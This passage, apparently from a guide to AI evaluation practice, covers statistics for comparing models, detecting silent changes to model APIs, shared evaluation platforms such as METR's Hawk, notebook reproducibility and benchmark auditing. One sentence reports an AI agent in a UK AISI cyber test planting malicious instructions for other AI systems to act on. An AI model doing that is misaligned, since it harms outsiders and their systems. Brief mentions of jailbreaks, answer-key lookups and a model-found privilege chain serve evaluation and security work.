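Suppose both models have the values in the example and their success rates have a correlation of 0.5, so that C = 0.08. With one attempt per item, the standard error of the difference is 4.9 points if the team ignores the pairing and 4.0 if it takes the pairing into account. This requires no extra attempts, but the team needs both models' scores on every item, which a leaderboard of averages does not provide.

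Even with pairing, 200 items are too few to detect small differences reliably. A true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 11 points here, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. Five attempts per item would lower this to about nine points. Miller gives a similar example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, where increasing the attempts per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

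When an evaluation compares more than two models, some pairs will appear to differ by chance, and six models make 15 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to any number of models. It compares six open models on 1,497 shared questions and argues that a ranking is credible only if the analysis accounts for both the pairing of scores by question and the number of comparisons.

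The formulas so far assume that items are independent. Many are not, such as several questions about one passage or the same question in ten languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of its questions wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller's correction adds up the products of the deviations from the mean for every pair of items in the same cluster c:

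clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the score on item i of cluster c, and s̄ is the average score. The correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 for RACE-H, another reading test. Coding items from the same project or security items on the same target machine may also need this correction.

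### What can change behind a model's name

A fixed snapshot name identifies the weights, but a provider can still change how it serves them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible changes. A provider may move the model to different hardware, update its serving software or respond to new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It may also use quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money, or route some requests to a lighter model at busy times. A stricter safety filter could lower a cybersecurity score by blocking more answers.

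With open-weight models, evaluators can compare providers that serve the same weights. Epoch AI found that GPQA-Diamond scores differed between providers for every model it tested, and that providers handled a recently released model noticeably worse than established models. In one case, the reasoning-effort setting failed to reach Amazon Bedrock from the gateway OpenRouter, so OpenAI's gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels.

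Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that affected its closed models. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's system began to send some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September, but the fix did not reach all of its own platforms until 16 September. The second fault was a configuration error on 25 August that caused some Claude models to insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic reversed that configuration on 2 September. The third fault, in a compiler, could make the software discard the most probable token, but only at certain batch sizes and with certain model configurations. On 4 September, Anthropic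 began to reverse the change behind this fault.

An evaluation run during those weeks could have received a lower score even though the model's name stayed the same. The effect of the routing fault would have depended partly on luck, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. It would also have depended on the platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's service. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or time of day, and attributes the whole episode to bugs.

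Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. It has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Anthropic took weeks to find these faults, so an outside team is unlikely to notice a similar one from a single benchmark score.

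### Checking the service with control items

An outside team can check for changes in the model service by sending the same control items before, during and after an evaluation. Results can vary even when the service hasn't changed, so the team has to test whether they differ by more than usual. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a statistical test of whether two sets of responses come from the same distribution.

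Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues detect model changes very cheaply by sending the single letter "x", asking for one token in reply and recording the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate between requests, but their averages are stable enough to reveal even a single step of additional training. The team checked 189 model endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, the method requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned.

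A later method needs only the text of the reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which a model's two leading first tokens are almost tied at temperature 0. Repeated requests return sometimes one token and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. With five such prompts and three daily samples of each, the team found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One provider's public changelog confirmed one case, in which it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger one. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

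Neither method identifies the cause of a change or shows that it would affect an evaluation score. When the 2025 team asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

Tests can miss changes that affect only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that a test comparing whole responses performed no better than chance when a different model answered only 20% of requests. A short check might therefore miss a fault like Anthropic's misrouting, which affected at most 16% of requests. The paper also found that the test had little power to detect quantisation in smaller models, and that differences in serving software could cause false alarms.

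Ordinary evaluation items are also useful because they measure the score itself, but they detect only large changes. With 20 control items, five attempts at each and a W of 0.08, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of 4.0 points. The team would reliably notice only shifts of about 11 points or more. It makes sense to use one-token probes for frequent checks and run the more expensive items when a probe indicates a change.

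The team should also test its detector. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* builds on a method by Kaplan (2026) that includes two tests. The first compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. The second checks whether the method finds a known change. For an evaluation through a provider, the team could take two samples within the same hour, then a third from a different snapshot.

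If the controls shift during a run, the team can repeat the affected items, but it cannot restore the earlier service. When comparing two models, it can reduce the effect of such shifts by alternating between the models instead of testing one after the other. Disturbances that affect both models will then largely cancel out, as will the time-of-day effects that Anthropic suspected in its resource experiments.

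### The cost of repeated agent runs

Whether more attempts are worth the money depends on what the team wants to learn. The table extends the example above and assumes that any added items resemble the original ones.

| Items | Attempts per item | Total attempts | Standard error, same items (points) | Standard error, new items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
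| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Repeating runs is useful for checking a reported score or testing whether a scaffold change improves results on a fixed benchmark. For claims about a model's general ability, the first few repeats provide most of the benefit of repetition, and after that only adding items helps much. One attempt at each of 1,000 items is better for such claims than five attempts at each of 200, but experts would first have to write and check 800 more items.

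Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs a team needs to detect an improvement on the same 500 problems with 80% power, given a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Detecting a ten-point improvement takes one run of each agent, a five-point improvement two, a two-point improvement nine and a one-point improvement 36. Their study used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per attempt. At that rate, nine runs of one agent would use 1.9 billion tokens and 36 runs would use 7.7 billion. If a million tokens cost an average of $1, nine runs would cost about $1,900 and 36 runs about $7,700 for each of the two agents being compared.

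Those sums are modest for a large developer but not for many academic groups, and some evaluations cost far more. Five runs of the Online Mind2Web test that Kapoor and colleagues skipped because of its price would have cost about $100,000. Short questions are much cheaper to repeat, and Epoch AI notes that evaluators usually average GPQA-Diamond scores over 8 to 32 runs.

When agents are expensive to run, a team can sensibly start by making two or three attempts at a sample of items, estimating B and W, and calculating how many more attempts it needs. A few attempts are enough to detect a large difference, so the team can save most of its budget for close comparisons. If it can't afford enough attempts to detect the difference that matters, it should say so before the run and report the result as inconclusive if no clear difference appears.

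Repeated attempts also reveal how often an agent succeeds if it can try again. If an agent solved an item in c of m attempts, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from m. The chance that all k succeed, written pass^k, is C(c, k) / C(m, k). DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could achieve with several tries should look at pass@5, since the average would greatly understate the risk.

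## Shared platforms for running evaluations

Repeating every item several times can mean thousands of agent attempts, more than most individual computers can handle. One machine is enough for a small test. According to UK AISI's *Model Providers*, a user testing OpenAI's models installs OpenAI's software package, enters an API key (the password for the company's service) and names the model in the command that starts Inspect. If ten researchers do this separately, each holds a provider key, their package versions diverge and their logs end up on ten computers.

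A shared platform runs evaluations on common servers, so everyone uses the same harness, model connections and log storage. Colleagues can find and rerun each other's evaluations without rebuilding anything. The main risk is that one fault in the platform can affect everyone's results.

### The layers of a platform

On 18 June 2026, UK AISI released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the infrastructure it had built over two years of testing frontier models. UK AISI says teams rarely document such infrastructure, and everyone attempting serious evaluation has had to build much of it from scratch. The Playbook divides the infrastructure into five layers, most of which have a counterpart in Hawk, METR's platform.

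| Layer | Purpose in the Playbook | Closest part of Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Build tests that others can repeat and compare across providers | Inspect |
| Isolate | Run agents' code safely, with stronger containment for riskier work | Sandboxes in containers or small virtual machines |
| Connect | Give researchers access to model providers, with audits and cost control | Middleman, Hawk's gateway |
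| Run | Supply the researcher's machine, data and computing power, and a way to deploy applications | Job server, log storage and web viewer |
| Scale | Host the largest open-weight models on supercomputers | None, though Middleman can call models a team hosts itself |

A team can adopt one layer without the others. UK AISI had already published a toolkit for the Isolate layer in August 2025. The Playbook links to code only where the institute has released it, so outsiders can copy the overall design but may have to write some of the software themselves.

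Few teams can afford the Scale layer, but unlike a closed service, it gives its users control over weights, serving software and hardware.

### One job on Hawk, from submission to viewer

METR's *Inspect Hawk* describes a platform for teams that regularly run large numbers of evaluations. The platform runs on Amazon Web Services. METR's *Architecture* explains how a job moves through the system.

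| Step | What Hawk standardises | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Format of the configuration, checks on the user and the models | The configuration, the user and any unpinned packages |
| Software environment | A fresh Python environment with Hawk's version of Inspect | Messages and errors during installation |
| Sandboxes | Isolation, default resources, no internet access unless the job asks for it | Processor and memory use about once a minute, if the operator enables this |
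| Model calls | Provider keys, routing, time limits, permissions | User, model, token counts and request sizes; full text is optional |
| Log storage | Inspect's log format, one folder per job | Settings, transcripts, scores and errors |
| Import | One database for all finished runs | A searchable copy of the results |
| Viewer | The same pages and filters for everyone | Who requested results or download links |

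A user submits the configuration file from the command line, a script or a web form. Hawk's server checks the user's signed login token, the file's format and the user's permission to use each model the file names. It also compares the requested limits, such as the number of items to run at once, with the operator's maximums. If a requested limit is too high, the server rejects the job instead of silently lowering the limit, so a new job runs with the values its author wrote.

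The server then starts a runner, the container in which Inspect runs. The runner creates an empty Python environment and installs the packages the job needs, so software left over from a colleague's job can't interfere. A version conflict can stop the job at this point. The runner can also run out of memory later, because every active transcript uses memory and Hawk by default allows up to 1,000 tasks at once and 1,000 items within each. Hawk doesn't restart a crashed runner automatically, so the user has to investigate and resume the job.

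Inspect then starts the sandboxes. A sandbox gets half a processor core and 2 GiB of memory if its item doesn't specify resources, but METR lets operators change the main container's processor share. Two Hawk deployments can therefore run the same item with different amounts of processing power. Hawk also writes each sandbox's limits into environment variables, because standard commands show the resources of the whole host machine, which are usually larger. An agent that reads these variables can plan its work better than the same agent could without them.

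Platform updates can change the sandboxes too. METR's *Security* describes an update that removed the network card from some high-security sandboxes. This left their virtual machines with up to one fewer virtual processor and 128 MiB less memory, and METR warns that results from before and after the change are "not directly comparable". The items, scaffold and configuration file could be the same in both sets.

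Kubernetes replaces a sandbox that crashes, but the replacement normally lacks any files the agent had created. Hawk checks only about once a minute for containers killed for running out of memory, so it can miss a sandbox that restarts between checks. When this happens, the disrupted attempt may look like an ordinary failure by the model.

Hawk sends model calls through Middleman, which checks the job's permission to use the model, adds the provider's key and forwards the request, according to METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)*. Researchers don't need their own keys, and an administrator can replace a key in one place. By default, Hawk runs only one copy of Middleman, so if that copy stops, every evaluation that depends on it loses access to its models. An operator can run several copies, but the copies need a shared cache to keep their keys and model lists consistent.

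The gateway's time limits can affect scores. OpenAI's client software normally resends a request if it receives nothing for ten minutes, which penalises models that reason for longer. For OpenAI's reasoning models, Hawk keeps the connection open for up to 30 minutes without a response. Without this setting, a team could repeat Sarkar's mistake of treating slow models as inaccessible. A job can also lose items if it allows fewer than two retries. Its credentials for Middleman expire and renew in the background, and the first retry after they expire may still use the old ones, even if the renewal worked.

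Some features don't work through the gateway. Middleman can't count tokens for models it reaches through Amazon Bedrock, so Inspect's compaction feature, which shortens an agent's history when it grows too long, fails on those models. An agent that completes long items through Anthropic's service could therefore fail them through Bedrock, even though the model's weights are the same. Users can bypass Middleman by supplying their own key and the provider's address, but Middleman then has no record of their calls.

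Inspect writes its logs directly to Amazon's file storage. When a run ends, an importer copies the results to a database, usually within about 15 to 70 seconds. The importer makes its first two attempts on cheap machines that Amazon can reclaim at any moment. If Amazon reclaims the machine both times, the importer makes a third attempt on a regular one. Imports that fail repeatedly for other reasons go to a queue that an operator has to check.

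Hawk's importer may never start on a new AWS account. METR's *Deploying Hawk on AWS* explains that the importer needs eight virtual processors of a particular type, but new accounts typically have a quota of four. The database then stays empty, although the logs are intact and users can still open them in the viewer. A team that calculates averages from the database should therefore first compare its list of runs with the stored logs.

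METR's viewer lets users filter attempts by score, compare runs, export results and search transcripts. It can also copy an earlier run's configuration into a new submission form, which makes an exact rerun easier to start. According to METR's *Web Viewer*, some large fields are incomplete in the searchable database, and a full-text search normally shows at most three matches per transcript. Someone counting how often agents looked up an answer should therefore search the individual transcripts or the original logs.

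### Who may use a model, read a transcript or see task code

Hawk uses two kinds of access group to restrict unreleased models and sensitive items to part of a team. Model groups control who may call a model and read the results of runs that used it. Code groups control access to task code and to the results of runs that used it. The organisation's login system lists a user's groups in the signed token that Hawk checks.

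Suppose a developer gives an evaluator an unreleased model, and a biology team has written private test items for it. An administrator assigns the model to one group and the code repository to another. A researcher in both groups can launch the evaluation and read the transcripts. A colleague who is only in the model group can call the model but can't read those transcripts, which contain the biology items. A biologist who is only in the code group can use the code but can't see the model's responses.

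If someone requests a model but isn't in that model's group, Middleman returns the same error as for a model that does not exist. This prevents users from discovering confidential models by guessing their names, but a researcher who sees the error can't tell whether they mistyped the name or lack permission.

A running job needs its own access, and it may contain code that nobody on the team has fully read. Hawk therefore has a token broker, a service that exchanges a job's proof of identity for temporary credentials. The credentials for log storage cover only the job's own folder, so one job cannot use them to read or overwrite another's results. The broker can also issue a token that gives read access to a single private GitHub repository for one hour. If the repository has an access rule, the broker issues the token only if the job declared that repository at launch.

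How well this works depends on how the operator and the user configure it. Hawk offers two kinds of credentials for a job. With user credentials, the runner holds the access token of the person who launched it, so task code can do whatever that person can do on Hawk. If that person is an administrator, the code could resume other people's runs or edit their scores, so METR recommends that administrators keep a separate identity for everyday work. With restricted credentials, the runner gets a token for that job only, limited to the models the job declares.

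Hawk can also require proof that a request for credentials comes from the job it names. This requirement is off by default for runs with user credentials, so Hawk logs a missing or mismatched proof but may still issue the credentials if the user's permissions are sufficient. For unreleased models or dangerous items, it makes sense to turn the requirement on and use restricted credentials.

A user who is removed from a group keeps some access. They can still list the model requests they made before removal, and can read the full text if the operator stores it and has enabled this feature. Anyone who has a download link can also use it until it expires, which takes between 15 minutes and an hour.

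Access rules can also limit which models may read transcripts. Hawk can block one developer's model from reading the output of another developer's private model. As a result, a second team that has permission to read the transcripts might still be unable to repeat the first team's automated search for cheating with the same model.

Group rules can fail if the cloud system beneath them has a flaw. UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes a two-week test of the institute's own research platform. Staff gave several frontier models an ordinary researcher's access to a test copy with no real data. One model found a five-step chain that let such a user reach other people's work and data without any action by the victims. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens. The live platform had the same weakness, which the institute has since fixed.

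UK AISI's engineers thought that a routine review would probably have missed the chain. A basic commercial alert system detected none of the agents' activity, although a more advanced one flagged some of it. A model that only read the source code reported the most serious flaws, but many of these reports were exaggerated or described harmless behaviour, and experienced engineers had to filter them out. Attacks on a running copy of the platform gave more conclusive results. A shared platform needs this kind of test more than individual computers do, because a similar flaw on separate machines might have exposed only one researcher's files.

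### Queues, spending caps and interrupted runs

Researchers on a shared platform compete for machines. On copies of Hawk with a queue, jobs can have low, medium or high priority, with medium as the default. A high-priority job does not interrupt work that has already started, and a smaller job with lower priority may start before it if only the smaller one fits on the available machines. An operator can also set Hawk to reject new jobs from anyone who already has 128 waiting or running, which catches scripts that submit too many by mistake.

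The priority also applies to model calls. If the operator has a separate high-priority key for a provider, Middleman uses it for high-priority jobs. Those jobs might get faster responses, which could raise scores on items with time limits. A team comparing two models should therefore give both runs the same priority.

In Hawk, a spending cap stops a job when the estimated cost of its model calls reaches a set amount. Hawk keeps the scores of finished attempts, cancels running attempts without scoring them, and doesn't start the rest. The estimate can differ from the provider's bill, and it omits calls that an agent makes directly from its sandbox. Calls already in progress can also push the total over the cap.

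Scores from a job that stopped at its cap may be biased, because short attempts finish first. For example, if a model solves 80% of an evaluation's 60 short items and 25% of its 40 long ones, its full score is 58%. If the cap stops the job after all the short items and eight of the long ones, the score on finished items is 50 out of 68, or 74%.

After raising the cap, the user can resume the job, and Hawk runs the cancelled and unstarted attempts from the beginning. This removes most of the bias, but a little may remain because the quick attempts stay in the results while the slow ones are rerun. If an agent fails more often on attempts that take longer, the final score will be slightly too high. It is better to estimate the cost from a small sample and set a cap that the run should never reach.

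Hawk users can resume a job after a crash, but the second part may run on different software from the first. Suppose a job with 500 items crashes after finishing 300, and the operator upgrades Hawk, including its version of Inspect, before the user resumes the job. Hawk keeps the 300 scores and starts a new runner, which installs the packages again. Unless the configuration file names an exact Inspect version, the remaining 200 items run on the new one. If the upgrade changed how Inspect scores answers, the combined result is not a valid score for either version.

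Packages without a pinned version can change in the same way, and so can other parts of the job:

- The priority returns to medium unless the user sets it again.
- If the operator has lowered a concurrency limit, Hawk reduces the job's setting to fit and displays a warning.
- If the job chooses its monitor (a model that reviews an agent's actions before they run) from a list of preferences, Hawk repeats the choice and may pick a different model.

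To prevent this, a team should pin the versions of Inspect and every other package before the first launch, and save the list of installed versions at the start of each part. If an important version has changed, rerunning all the items is safest. If that costs too much, the team can rerun a sample of the earlier items on the new software and check whether their scores shift by more than chance would explain. Either way, the published result should identify which items came from which part.

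### How Inspect replaced separate frameworks

Several evaluation organisations initially built their own software. *Case Study* (Allaire, 2024) presented Inspect as a way to encourage collaboration on AI safety testing, particularly in the public sector. Inspect's creator, J.J. Allaire, was then an engineer at UK AISI and had previously worked on RStudio, a widely used program for statistical analysis.

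Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tried Inspect for three months and then retired its own framework. It told UK AISI that Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves", including interpretability tools and secure sandboxes for agents. Apollo now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect.

METR made a similar change. It developed a platform called Vivaria, released it as open-source software in 2024, and later moved to Inspect, though it kept some of its older infrastructure. METR's *Upstream Repo Sync* shows that Hawk's code came from four existing repositories, one of which contained Middleman. METR now contributes code to Inspect, which it describes as central to its evaluations.

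These examples show that specialised evaluators found Inspect good enough to replace software they had designed themselves. But UK AISI chose these examples for the announcement of its own Playbook, and neither evaluator reports whether its results became easier to reproduce. Apollo said it switched because Inspect saved engineering time.

### The case for a common stack and its costs

A common set of tools makes it easier for organisations to check each other's work. If two organisations use Inspect, each can run the other's items and read its logs without converting anything. Fixes also reach all users, so an improvement to a sandbox or scorer can help teams that would never have found the problem themselves. By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect.

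Bugs in a shared platform also reach all its users. Inspect's two over-generous scorers, fixed in October 2026, could have inflated results at any organisation that used them. Two government institutes could have run the faulty code, obtained the same score and treated their agreement as confirmation. When a result will influence the release of a dangerous model, at least one check should therefore use different software. HELM and the original MMLU code provided such checks for LLaMA.

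Standard settings can have the same effect. In 2026, an AI agent in a UK AISI cybersecurity test planted malicious instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and act on them. CyberScoop reported that the institute said it had deliberately allowed internet access, which was standard in its cybersecurity tests. A permissive standard setting exposes outsiders to risk in every run that uses it. Hawk's default of no internet access is safer, but an item that needs the internet will fail if its author forgets to request access.

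The number of contributors is also a poor guide to how many people could maintain the core of Inspect. Allaire, who created Inspect, has since founded Meridian Labs and no longer works at UK AISI, which released the software. That could make Inspect less dependent on one government's budget, but UK AISI now relies partly on people it does not employ. Hawk has a much smaller community, and had only ten stars (user bookmarks) on METR's GitHub page. If METR stopped developing Hawk, another organisation could continue the public code, but would first have to learn how a large system works.

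Hawk also depends on Amazon Web Services (AWS) for its job server, database, file storage, importer and internal messaging, so moving it to another cloud would require substantial changes. The evaluations are easier to move, because users can run the same configuration file on their own computers and the logs are ordinary Inspect logs that other Inspect users can open. A team can limit its dependence on Amazon by keeping Hawk's special functions out of its task code and storing copies of the logs outside AWS.

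Running Hawk also takes work. A first installation creates about 460 AWS resources and typically takes 30 to 45 minutes, but approval for enough computing power can take days. METR offers a reduced setup that runs one small evaluation at a time. The owner pays for some servers and networking even when nobody is using Hawk, and someone has to manage permissions, install upgrades and investigate failed jobs. UK AISI's job advertisement *Software Engineer* mentions several teams that build the institute's shared tools, large-scale evaluation systems and model hosting.

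Few academic groups could employ such a staff. A small team that tests public models can run Inspect on one well-documented machine, pin its software versions and keep all its logs in a shared folder. If the team needs shared provider keys, it can add LiteLLM, a separate gateway that works with Inspect, without adopting a full platform. A full platform is easier to justify when many people run agents every week, or when an organisation has to prove who had access to an unreleased model.

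## Notebooks, task writing and expert review

A platform can run an evaluation thousands of times, but people still have to write the items, check the grading and interpret the results. Many use computational notebooks for this work. A notebook combines blocks of code, called cells, with explanatory text and the output of each cell. In Jupyter, the most widely used system, a user can run one cell, look at the result beneath it and decide what to try next.

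Notebooks are well suited to exploring results. Inspect's *Log Dataframes* describes functions that turn saved logs into tables, with one row for each run, item or message. In a few minutes, a researcher can list the attempts that ran out of time, read some of their transcripts and plot success against tokens used. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Viz* adds interactive charts that work inside a notebook. Notebooks also help domain experts who don't use the command line. An engineer can prepare a cell that runs one item, and a biologist can then change the item's wording and see how a model responds.

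### Hidden state and missing dependencies

A notebook keeps its variables in the memory of a running program, and they can stop matching the code on the screen, a problem programmers call hidden state. Users can run cells in any order, and a cell's effects remain after they edit or delete it. *Fine-Grained Lineage for Safer Notebook Interactions* (2020) points out that users have to remember what they did, because the screen doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct it.

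Suppose a model solved 100 of 200 items in one batch and 120 of 200 in another. One notebook cell loads the first batch, and the next cell adds the second batch to the same table. The correct score is 220 out of 400, or 55%. If the analyst accidentally runs the second cell twice, the table has 600 rows and the score becomes 340 out of 600, or 56.7%, even though the code looks correct. The extra rows also make the standard error too small.

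Cells that are unsafe to rerun are common. Freund, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *FlowBook*, flagged 203 of them in 61 notebooks from Kaggle, a data-science competition website. For at least 62% of these, rerunning the cell or a related one changed a visible result. Their software blocks such cells and marks outputs that may be out of date. *Plainbook* (2026), a system for people who describe their analysis in ordinary language, always runs cells in order because its users can't easily keep track of variables. That restriction would also suit domain experts who don't program.

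Notebook files also don't record which versions of software libraries they need. They store outputs and execution numbers alongside the code, so rerunning a notebook changes the file even if the code is the same. A reviewer who compares two versions may have to find one edited line among dozens of changed numbers and charts. Some programmers delete the outputs before saving a version, but then nobody can compare a later rerun with the original results.

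### What happened when researchers reran public notebooks

Two large studies measured how often public notebooks still work. *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, 2019) collected notebooks from GitHub, removed duplicates, and tried to run every Python notebook with a clear execution order, allowing up to five minutes for each. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (Samuel and Mietchen, 2024) used a similar method on notebooks linked to published articles, but tried to run only those that came with a list of required packages.

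| | Pimentel and colleagues | Samuel and Mietchen |
|---|---|---|
| Notebooks collected | 1,450,071 | 27,271 |
| Notebooks attempted | 863,878 | 15,817 |
| Order of cells | As numbered in the saved file | Top to bottom |
| Ran without errors | 208,323 (24.1%) | 1,203 (7.6%) |
| Gave the same results | 34,836 (4.0%) | 879 (5.6%) |

Missing packages were the most common obstacle in both studies. They stopped 29% of the attempts by Pimentel and colleagues, while undefined names, which can result from hidden state, stopped 15%. In the biomedical study the figures were 42% and 2.5%, and the listed packages failed to install for another third of the notebooks. Unrecorded dependencies therefore seem to be the bigger practical problem, though the biomedical figures may understate errors from hidden state, because Samuel and Mietchen recorded only the first error in each notebook and a missing package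 usually stops a notebook near the top. Running cells out of order was common in the 2019 study, occurring in 36% of the notebooks with a clear execution order.

These success rates are low partly because neither team repaired anything by hand. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) reports that the share of notebooks that reproduced their results rose from 4.90% to 15.04% when Pimentel's team later tried different cell orders. *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar, 2025) reports that 81.5% of 42,546 popular notebooks failed as published, but the researchers judged only 21.3% to be beyond repair. Most of the others lacked a file or a package. The team had a language model invent some of the missing data files. Invented data can make the code run but can't reproduce the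 original result.

Many public notebooks are personal experiments, so these rates don't predict how often a careful evaluation team's notebooks would fail. But the same problems can break any notebook, and a team can prevent most of them.

### Keeping the official run out of the notebook

A workable rule is to do the official run from versioned code and use notebooks to analyze the saved logs. The team starts the run from a configuration file with pinned versions, and the harness writes the logs. The notebook opens copies of those logs and produces the tables and charts. If hidden state in the notebook spoils a chart, anyone can restart the notebook and recompute the chart from the same logs. If the notebook called the model itself, the team might not be able to tell which prompt or settings produced each answer.

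Before publication, a colleague should run the notebook from top to bottom in a clean environment with pinned packages. The notebook should also check that the table contains the expected number of items and attempts, which would have exposed the 600 rows in the example above.

Code that decides which answers are correct or which attempts to exclude can change the score. It belongs in a tested module in the repository, where other people can review it, rather than a notebook. Pimentel and colleagues found testing tools in only 1.5% of valid Python notebooks. A domain expert can still try out prompts in a notebook, as long as an engineer copies the final wording into the task code and nobody reports the trial scores as results.

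### From an expert's idea to an accepted item

Suppose a biologist wants to test whether an agent can analyse routine laboratory data. The agent receives a file of readings that measure the cloudiness of a baker's yeast culture, which increases as the yeast grows. It has to calculate the doubling time, which is how long the culture takes to double in size.

The biologist first writes a specification. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how volunteers for the Inspect Evals collection had to write a plan covering scope, method, scoring and checks before writing any code. A project manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan. For the yeast item, the plan would state the ability being tested, the units, the accepted range of answers and where the agent should save its result. Review can catch an item that tests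 the wrong thing, such as one whose instructions include the formula and so test arithmetic more than biology.

The team then writes a reference solution, a script that solves the item inside the agent's container and submits its answer to the real grader. If the grader rejects the answer, the cause may be a missing package, a wrong file path or a mistake in the answer key. The team should also check that the grader rejects an empty file and a plausible wrong answer. The reference solution tests only one correct answer, so the grader may still reject others.

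The agent also has to explain its method, so the biologist writes a rubric for grading the explanation. "Uses only the period of steady growth" is a better criterion than "Shows good understanding" because a grader can check it against the text. Two graders could reasonably disagree about the vaguer one. Drafting the rubric this early can reveal a criterion that is missing from the instructions.

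A second expert then attempts the item with only the information the agent will get. Suppose the readings rise from 0.15 to 0.45 in 180 minutes. The author knows that the growth medium alone adds 0.05 to each reading, so the true rise is from 0.10 to 0.40, which is two doublings of 90 minutes each. The second expert assumes that the machine has already corrected for the medium, so the culture has tripled and the doubling time is 114 minutes. Both calculations are sound, but the instructions didn't say that the readings were uncorrected. The author already knew this and would probably not have noticed the omission.

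Trial runs with models come next. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* recommends starting with a cheap model and a few items, since early runs mostly find bugs. A capable model should then attempt the item to check whether the limits are high enough. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* notes that some models describe a plan in one turn and act on it in the next, so a turn limit that suits one model may cut off another. Trial runs also reveal broken tools and items that every model solves easily.

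Scores don't explain why an attempt passed or failed, so someone has to read the transcripts. In the yeast item, an agent might answer "1.5 hours" and fail because the grader expected a number close to 90. Another might pass because it found the reference solution in a leftover file. *ReconBench* (Amanfu, 2026) tested whether language models could reconstruct signalling networks in heart cells, and traced the main failure to a format problem, a mismatch in how the software extracted answers, rather than to poor reasoning. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* asks for a separate transcript analysis for each model, using a random sample of 100 transcripts if there are more than that.

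Finally, an engineer who did not write the item reviews the code. This review can catch an unpinned dataset, a prompt that mentions a tool the agent doesn't have, or code that records a crashed sandbox as a wrong answer. Inspect Evals advises authors to let unexpected errors stop the run, because silent failures are harder to find. It also uses language models for a first review of proposed changes. Contributors may write code with AI, but a person has to review and test it before submission.

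Any repair can introduce a new fault, so if the team changes the grader to accept hours, it should rerun the reference solution and the wrong answers. For secret items, access rules may limit who can act as the second expert, so the team should arrange that person's access early.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro contains many faults of the kind this procedure is meant to catch. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

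An automated filter first examined each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In the first, several AI agents independently examined each task by inspecting the project's code, running the tests and studying common failures, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

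In the second, five experienced software engineers, trained on the benchmark's goals and fault categories, reviewed each flagged task. Each engineer formed an opinion from the instructions, tests and reference solution before reading the automated analysis, and uncertain cases or disagreements went to further review. The engineers found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Their judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases.

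OpenAI describes four main types of fault:

- Tests demand a particular implementation that the instructions don't mention, so they reject working solutions.
- Instructions leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that a programmer could not reasonably infer.
- Tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass.
- Instructions point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

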